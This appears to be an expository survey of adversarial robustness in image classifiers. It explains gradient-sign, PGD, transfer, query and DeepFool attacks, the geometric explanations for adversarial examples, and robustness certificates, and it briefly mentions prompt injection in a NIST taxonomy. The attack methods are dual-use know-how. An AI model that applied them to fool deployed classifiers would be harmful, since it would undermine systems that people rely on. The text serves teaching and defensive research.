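# Adversarial robustness of machine learning models, and how interpretation and tuning bear on it

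## Adversarial examples, interpretation and tuning in brief

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep answering correctly when someone has altered its input to make it fail. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers. An attacker can change every pixel of an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the model will switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, with high confidence in both. The same model may do very well on ordinary test images, so a high test score doesn't show that it is robust.

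### Classifiers and their boundaries

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input is a vector $x$ with one number for each pixel and colour channel. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so $x$ has 3,072 entries, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a score $f(x)_c$ for every class $c$ and returns the class with the highest score. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

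Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network does badly on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

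The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score and the classifier switches from one answer to another. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker succeeds by moving an input across the boundary, which makes the margin negative.

### The formal definition

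Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark and leaderboard for robust image classifiers, define a successful adversarial perturbation as a vector $\delta$ with

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The altered input $x+\delta$ is the adversarial example. $\Delta$ should contain only changes that leave the correct answer as it was, or the definition loses its point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the extreme case: an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, and that fools every classifier.

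Most work describes $\Delta$ by a norm, which measures the size of $\delta$, and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest size allowed. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single entry. The usual example in this literature is an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so no value may move by more than 8 of those steps, about 3% of the range, but all 3,072 values may move at once. For the L2 norm on the same images, RobustBench sets a budget of 0.5. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But under the L2 budget an attacker can change a single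 value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the L-infinity budget permits. A robustness figure therefore means very little unless its norm and budget are given.

The 8/255 budget is a convention, and not everyone accepts it. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls it unrealistically strong because even simple detectors identify the altered images almost perfectly. The paper also reports that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not carry over well to larger ones. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, since it does not cover rotations and colour changes. These objections count against using a CIFAR-10 score to predict how a deployed system will perform, but they matter less when comparing two models under the same conditions.

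An attack may aim at any wrong label, as in the definition above, or at a chosen one. It may also leave the budget open. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest L2 change that makes the classifier return a chosen label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Here $f$ is the label itself and $m$ is the number of input values. The solution gives the distance from $x$ to the region where the model assigns the label $l$, whereas a test with a fixed budget shows only whether a change within that budget succeeds for each image.

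Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, which uses the fixed-budget version, is the percentage that it classifies correctly for every $\delta$ in $\Delta$. Nobody can check every $\delta$ for a large network (the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer), so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these are often far below the true value. The gap between clean and robust accuracy remains wide. The top entry in a copy of the RobustBench table on Nicholas Carlini's website is a 2023 network with 93.27% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy.

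### Two gradient attacks

The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds, for each entry of the input, the rate at which the loss changes as that entry changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, delivers it cheaply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack with a single step. Near $x$ the loss is roughly $L(\theta,x,y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L$, and under an L-infinity budget the $\delta$ that makes this largest moves every entry by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

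$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps the direction of the gradient for each pixel (up or down) and discards its size, because this norm lets every pixel move equally far, however much it matters. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this fast gradient sign method with $\varepsilon=0.25$ made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget is large, but MNIST images are close to pure black and white, and people still read the altered digits easily.

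The single step relies on the straight-line approximation holding across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step leaves the allowed set, the projection $\Pi_{x+\Delta}$ moves the image to the nearest point in the set. For the L-infinity norm, this means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original and, in practice, to the valid pixel range. The method is called descent because increasing the loss is equivalent to descending its negative.

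Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 when training on CIFAR-10, and 20 such steps for their hardest test. Seven steps could move a pixel by 14/255, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget. They started each run from a random point inside the budget, and when they repeated the attack from 100,000 starting points on single images, the final losses were close together. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from the networks they tried; other defences have required stronger test suites and adaptive attacks designed against the particular defence.

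### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they know and what they may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients exactly. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks that access, so they train or obtain a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it and submit them to the target. In a query attack, the attacker uses only the target's outputs for chosen inputs, either scores or just labels, to search by trial and error for a change that works.

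Mądry and colleagues show how much the attacker's position matters. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255 throughout. They had hardened the network by adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images recomputed at each step.

| Attack | Where the gradients come from | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| Gradient sign, one step | the target (white-box) | 56.1% |
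| PGD, 7 steps | the target (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the target (white-box) | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy (transfer) | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on unaltered images only (transfer) | 86.0% |

The last of these attacks, run alone, would have made the network look almost immune. Attacks can also transfer better than they did from the ordinary copy. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of MNIST and computed perturbations for one of them. When scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, these perturbations made the other classifier misclassify 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. Attackers can therefore do damage with a substitute trained on different data, at least when the target has no particular defence.

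Query attacks can also be used to check white-box results. A defence may make the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples, and a search that needs no gradients can then succeed where PGD fails. RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes a black-box query attack called Square Attack.

The main American reference for official vocabulary is a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The current text, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), is a draft published on 9 November 2026. NIST is taking comments until 18 December, so its terms may still change. The draft sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its keywords include evasion, data poisoning, privacy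 breach and abuse. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, in which an attacker manipulates the inputs to a finished model, while poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns. The March 2025 edition had further categories for generative systems, according to the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. NIST (2026) describes the new draft as focused on agentic systems, which are models that take actions as well as produce answers. The draft uses "SI" where readers would expect "AI". ExecutiveGov, a news site on the US government, attributes this to an executive order that has agencies write "super intelligence" in official documents.

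### Worst cases and ordinary disturbances

An adversarial perturbation is the worst change an attacker can find within the allowed size, and random noise of the same size is a much weaker test. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to digits with a standard deviation equal to the whole pixel range. People could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that zero-mean noise has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, so its effects on different pixels mostly cancel, while an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up. Training on noise therefore helps little. Their digit network misclassified 89.4% of gradient-sign examples after ordinary training, and between 86% and 90% after training with random noise of the same maximum size.

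Natural corruptions such as blur, fog or heavy image compression are often visible, but nobody chooses them to fool the model. RobustBench scores models on them by average accuracy over corruption types and severities, without searching for the worst case. In a distribution shift, the images may be clean, but they come from a different source than the training data, such as another camera or country. Good results on one of these tests do not establish good results on the others.

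### Origins

Attacks on classifiers predate the current interest in neural networks. Spammers evaded linear filters by adding harmless words to their messages, and *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces the first systematic work on evasion to spam filtering. Around 2013, some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist such attacks. Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear version.

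*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted 2017) describes an attack that works much like PGD. It follows the gradient of the classifier's score and projects the sample back whenever it has moved further than a set distance from the original. On PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. The attacker needed little knowledge of the target, since the attack worked nearly as well using a substitute trained on 100 files that the target had labelled. The attack at first stalled on neural networks because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, which made them look much safer. It recovered once Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew samples towards legitimate files.

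Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013, after finding that imperceptible changes to any image they tried could make large image networks misclassify it. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step gradient-sign attack and proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation, reporting more nonlinearity along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions.

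### Interpretation and tuning

Interpretation methods try to explain in human terms what a trained model responds to. Some produce attribution maps, which score each part of an image by how much it contributed to the answer. Others look for features inside the network, either by collecting the images that most strongly activate one unit or by training a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that represents a layer's activity as a few features from a large dictionary. An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong. Szegedy and colleagues devoted half of the paper that named adversarial examples to this problem. They found that the images that most strongly activate a single unit share an evident theme, but so do the images that most strongly activate a random combination of units. This weakens the case for treating individual units as the network's basic features.

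Tuning includes choosing training settings and fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a new task. The settings include the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). People usually choose these settings for clean accuracy, but they also move the decision boundary. When Szegedy and colleagues raised the weight decay of a linear digit classifier from 0.0001 to 1, the average change needed to fool it rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but its test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

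In an early study, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on gradient-sign examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also noticed that its weights had become more localised and easier to interpret. Both results are limited evidence, because the first rests on a weak one-step attack and the second on looking at pictures of the weights. Together they connect interpretation to tuning by raising the question of whether inspecting a model can reveal its weak points, and whether training choices can then remove them or merely hide them from the attack in use.

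## Why a small change can cross a decision boundary

Adversarial examples for a linear classifier can be calculated by hand. Repeating the same calculation in short steps finds them in deep networks too. The calculation does not explain why the boundary lies so close to the data, and the existing geometric explanations depend on assumptions about the data that real images only partly meet.

### The linear case

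With two classes, a linear classifier computes a single score $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ holds one weight for each input value and $b$ is a constant. The sign of the score decides the class, so the boundary is the flat surface where $s(x)=0$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Under an L-infinity budget each term can contribute at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and an attacker who wants to lower the score gets the full amount from every term at once by setting $\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i)$. The largest possible shift is therefore

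$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}|w\cdot\delta| = \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1 ,$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. Under the L2 norm the shortest route to the boundary runs along $w$ itself, and its length is $|s(x)|/\|w\|_2$.

Suppose an input has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the score is 0.6. The L1 norm of the weights is 30.72, so an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the score by about 0.96. This lowers the score to −0.36 and flips the answer. A change of about 5/255 per value would have been enough. If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, independently and with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, about 0.017. Random noise would need a fluctuation of more than 34 standard deviations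 to flip this answer.

Goodfellow and colleagues built their linear explanation on this sum. If the weights have average size $m$ and there are $n$ inputs, the worst-case shift is $\varepsilon mn$, which grows in proportion to $n$ even though no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. They trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The gradient-sign attack is exactly the worst case for this model, and with $\varepsilon=0.25$ it raised the error rate from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99%.

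Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with $n$, so the ratio between the shift and the score stays the same if weights and pixels keep their typical sizes. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, more than fifty times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier at each size. The L2 perturbation that fooled 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. They also constructed a problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is all black or all white, depending on the class. The classifier learns to weight the right half evenly, so an image reaches the boundary only if that half is turned mid-grey, and then a person couldn't name the class either.

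A large number of inputs doesn't make a classifier fragile by itself, so the objection is sound. The scores of the data must also be small compared with what the weights could produce. In the worked example, the score of 0.6 is small compared with the range of 30.72 that pixel values between 0 and 1 allow. But the objection doesn't apply to the gap between worst-case and random noise, which depends only on the weights.

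### Following the gradient to the boundary

A deep network has no single $w$, but near any input its gradient can stand in for one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this into a method for estimating the distance to the boundary. For two classes and a score $f$, each step is

$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i),$$

which would land exactly on the boundary if the network were linear. The algorithm takes the step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. The steps tend to end on the boundary itself, so a final stretch of 2% carries the input across.

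With more than two classes, the algorithm estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class by dividing the gap between that class's score and the current class's score by the norm of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary. This may not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring class, because a larger gap can close over a shorter distance if the gradients differ more.

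On GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image vector. For one CIFAR-10 network the figure was 2.3%. Szegedy and colleagues' slower optimisation gave 2.4% on the same CIFAR-10 network, but took over 50 seconds per image, compared with about one for DeepFool. The gradient-sign method needed 12%, but this comparison is biased in DeepFool's favour because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one $\varepsilon$ for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, and measured the perturbations in L2, although the method is designed for L-infinity. DeepFool is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the nearest boundary point, so each of its results is an upper bound on the true distance.

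A longer step along the gradient sign does not always fool more images, which suggests that the straight-line approximation fails over long distances. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates of around 63–69% on ImageNet for perturbation budgets from 2 to 32. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets even a very large $\varepsilon$ left some images correctly classified.

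*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* gives more direct evidence about the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and behave linearly within each. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its gradient-sign example should be in the same region, but the paper found that they were not. However, the slope may change only slightly between regions, so counting regions doesn't show how bad the linear approximation is. DeepFool's small perturbations suggest that the slope is a good guide over short distances if the attacker keeps recomputing it.

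### Random noise and the curvature of the boundary

In the worked example, the ratio between worst-case and random shifts was about 55, the square root of 3,072. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that a similar ratio holds for nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are flat enough. Let $r^*$ be the shortest perturbation that changes the label and $d$ the number of inputs. A random direction of unit length has a component of about $1/\sqrt d$ along $r^*$, so random noise has to be roughly $\sqrt d$ times as long as $r^*$ to cross a flat boundary.

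They also studied an intermediate case, where an attacker can search for the worst change only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The perturbation needed is then $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see.

Fawzi and colleagues measured this factor on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces ranging from the full space down to one with a hundredth of its dimensions. The average ratio of measured to predicted length stayed between 1.00 and 1.10.

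The proof depends on curvature. At each point on the boundary between two classes, consider the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side. The curvature $\kappa$ is one divided by the radius of the smallest such ball over both sides and all boundary points, so a flat boundary has $\kappa=0$. The result requires roughly

$$\kappa\,\|r^*\|_2 \le 0.2\,\frac{m}{d}$$

when $m$ is large, with a stricter limit when $m$ is small. An extreme case shows why some condition is necessary. If an image sits at the centre of a spherical region, every direction reaches the boundary after the same distance, and random noise is as harmful as the worst case.

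We can be less sure that real networks meet the condition than the close agreement suggests, because Fawzi and colleagues could not estimate $\kappa$ reliably in so many dimensions. They instead plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which were nearly flat except where the boundaries of two classes met. The curvature of some of these slices satisfied the condition for subspaces of about $d/1000$ dimensions, which is still far from the single dimension of purely random noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) provides some of the missing evidence, reporting experiments in which bounds of this kind accurately predicted how deep image classifiers respond to random noise.

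Curvature therefore governs the ratio between two distances, and it leaves open how far away the boundary is. A flat boundary can lie at any distance from the data. (The smoothness of the loss, which training settings affect, is a related property, but it concerns the input gradient and not the shape of the boundary.)

### One perturbation for most images

DeepFool computes a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single one can serve for most natural images. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, states the two requirements on such a vector $v$ as

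$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\rho ,$$

where $\hat k(x)$ is the label that the classifier returns, $\xi$ limits the size of the perturbation and $\rho$ is the share of images on which it may fail. The perturbations were almost imperceptible and also worked well on networks other than the one used to compute them.

In a two-class linear model, a single vector $v$ cannot push most images in a balanced dataset across the boundary. Adding $v$ shifts every score by the same amount, so it pushes one class towards the boundary and the other away from it. With many classes, a single vector can push most images out of their own regions, but only if the boundaries near different images face in related directions. If the directions were unrelated, a fixed vector would have only a tiny component along most of them and would do little better than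 random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore interpret their result as evidence of geometric correlations between different parts of the boundary.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the observation that images fill only a thin part of pixel space. Test accuracy depends on where the decision boundary cuts through that part. Outside it, the boundary can tilt until it is nearly parallel to the data, so that a short step off the data crosses the boundary.

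They measured the lean against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary is the perpendicular bisector between the two averages. Suppose that another linear boundary also passes through the midpoint, but at an angle $\varphi$ to the bisector. The distance from each average image to the boundary is then

$$\tfrac12\,\|\bar x_1-\bar x_2\|_2\,\cos\varphi ,$$

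where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the two averages. It shrinks towards zero as the tilt approaches 90 degrees.

Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the images hardly vary reduces accuracy only slightly. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, but brings a typical point about six times closer to the boundary.

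Ordinary training can produce such a tilt by overfitting. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines (another kind of linear classifier) to separate 3s from 7s under seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. The tilt was about 4 degrees under the strongest penalty and 83 under the weakest. By the formula above, the average digit is roughly eight times closer to the boundary at 83 degrees than at 4. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With too little regularisation, the weights depended on directions in which the data vary little, and both the weights and the perturbations that fooled the classifier looked like random noise.

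Good regularisation does not always keep the boundary far from the images. In a further test, Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that every direction had the same variance, a common preparation step called whitening, and chose the regularisation that gave the best performance. The classifier misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, yet its boundary lay about $10^{-18}$ from the original images in pixel distance. The penalty applied to the rescaled data, so it did not limit the tilt in pixel space.

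All of these experiments used linear classifiers. The extension to deep networks is a hypothesis, based on the perturbations looking faint and noise-like in both cases. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) builds on this hypothesis by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt. It reports as support that adversarial examples for networks trained against stronger attacks lie closer to the set of realistic images. This result fits the conjecture but does not measure the tilt.

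### Concentration on spheres

Adversarial examples also appear without overfitting or thin directions, so these cannot fully explain them. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as "Adversarial Spheres"), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. The points were spread evenly over each sphere in 500 dimensions, so no direction had less variance than another. One network was trained on 50 million points, each used only once, and then made no errors on 20 million test points.

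An attack that moved points along the sphere, keeping them within the data distribution, still found errors. On the inner sphere, these errors were an average distance of 0.18 from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

They explain the result with a theorem about the sphere that holds for any classifier. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, at most one half. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

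$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The proof first asks which arrangement of errors would keep them furthest from everything else, and the answer is a single round cap. But in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever pole one starts from. A cap that holds 1% of the surface must therefore reach down nearly to the equator, and most points are close to its edge.

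In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of roughly one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models with three architectures, and the distances measured for these models all came close to the limit.

Even on spheres, the theorem allows a model to have no adversarial examples if it makes no errors. A simple network with quadratic units learned the task perfectly when it had unlimited data. When it had only a million points, its boundary was wrong along 325 of the 500 axes, though random testing again revealed no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a feature that yields a near-perfect robust classifier for the same data. The construction uses the fact that random points on the inner sphere are almost all the same distance apart, while points on the outer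 sphere are farther apart.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the concentration argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its conclusion holds for a boundary of any shape, but only if each class takes up enough of the space. Evidence from MNIST suggests that photographs do not meet this condition. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would have allowed errors about five times further away, so concentration does not explain why the network's errors were so close. Adversarial training provides further evidence against this explanation, since it can raise robustness without lowering test error. *From Approximation to Emergence*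 (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also argues that concentration is probably not a sufficient explanation, because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere.

The same analysis gives more support to boundary tilting. MNIST digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in many others. Gilmer and colleagues found a flat boundary along one low-variance direction that misclassified just 0.01% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 0.084 from them. Real images therefore have the low-variance directions that tilting requires. It remains unproven that deep networks tilt along them because of overfitting. Networks may instead depend on these directions because they contain non-robust features, which help predict the label.

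### Estimating the distance from below

DeepFool limits the distance to the boundary only from above. A guarantee needs a limit from below, a distance within which no adversarial example exists. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive one from a limit on how fast the margin can fall. Suppose that the network assigns class $c$ to an input $x$. For each rival class $j$, let $L_j$ be the largest gradient norm of $f_c-f_j$ anywhere in a ball of radius $R$ around $x$. This is a local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope that an attacker could exploit there. The label cannot change as long as

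$$\|\delta\|_p < \min\left\{\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f(x)_c-f(x)_j}{L_j},\; R\right\}.$$

$L_j$ uses the L2 norm of the gradient for an L2 budget and the L1 norm for an L-infinity budget. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the first term is the exact distance to the boundary, as in the worked example. In a deep network, the gradient varies, and the bound is only as accurate as the value used for $L_j$.

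Computing that value exactly is impractical for large networks. Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling gradients at random points in the ball and inferring the maximum with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They call the resulting estimate of the safe distance the CLEVER score. Computing the score requires no attack and scales to ImageNet networks, where the score broadly agreed with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed.

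Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, replied that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, undefended network. The function rounds each input value up to one of 255 levels per unit interval, so the images hardly change and the network remains just as vulnerable. Because a staircase is flat except at its jumps, randomly sampled gradients are practically always zero, and the score comes out as if the network were constant. Weng and colleagues' theory excludes functions that jump, but Goodfellow showed that a function with steep ramps in place of the jumps satisfies the theory, and that random samples can miss the slope almost as often.

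The staircase is a deliberate case of gradient masking. Masking can also happen by accident, when a unit in the network saturates and the computer rounds its tiny gradient down to zero. Weng and colleagues reported better CLEVER scores for networks that used defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own output probabilities. According to Gilmer and colleagues, later work found that distillation did not increase robustness. Goodfellow warned that scores could be wrong in this way, though the later work doesn't prove that they were wrong for those particular networks.

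In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded to Goodfellow by replacing a non-differentiable input transformation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and demonstrated this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. This works if the evaluator knows which component hides the gradient. Goodfellow had allowed for that case, but he was still concerned about unnoticed numerical error, because the CLEVER score does not show when its assumptions fail.

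## Predictive but fragile patterns in the training data

A network may depend on directions in which images hardly vary because it has overfitted, or because those directions carry real information about the label. In the second case, adversarial examples would arise because training for accuracy rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns so faint that a small perturbation reverses them. Preventing overfitting would not remove this weakness, since the patterns also predict the labels of new images.

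### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which this happens. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

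The last $d$ features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $p=0.95$, the first feature alone gives 95% accuracy. Each of the others is almost useless alone. If $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d=0.03$, its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time.

Their average is another matter. Averaging $d$ independent values divides the variance by $d$, so

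$$\frac1d\sum_{i=2}^{d+1}x_i\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\eta y,\tfrac1d\right).$$

The mean now lies $\eta\sqrt d=3$ standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on this average more than on the first feature.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$ can subtract $2\eta y$ from every weak feature. The average then has mean $-\eta y$, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. In the example, the attack changes no value by more than 0.06, which is too little to reverse the first feature, whose values are 1 and −1.

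Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ under this attack. When the attack alters an input with label $+1$ whose first feature is correct, the input's weak features follow the distribution of class $-1$, so it looks exactly like an unaltered member of class $-1$ whose first feature is wrong. A classifier that gets the attacked input right must therefore get the unaltered one wrong. Unaltered inputs whose first feature is wrong make up a share $1-p$ of the data, so a classifier with total error $\delta$ can get at most a fraction $\delta/(1-p)$ of them wrong. Multiplying by $p$, the share of inputs whose first feature is correct, gives the limit. (The remaining inputs cannot raise it, because errors on them add less robust accuracy.) With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy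 has at most 19% robust accuracy, whereas one that uses only the first feature gets 95% on both. More training data would not help, because the limit follows from the distribution itself.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under its own definition. In the worked example, a typical attacked input is over three million times more likely to belong to the other class, even when its first feature is still correct, so someone who knew only the statistics would change their answer too. The model therefore describes images only if human judgement decides which answer is correct and people ignore some of the patterns that predict that answer.

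### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the idea to real images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For labels of $\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

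$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A non-robust feature satisfies the first condition, but an attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative.

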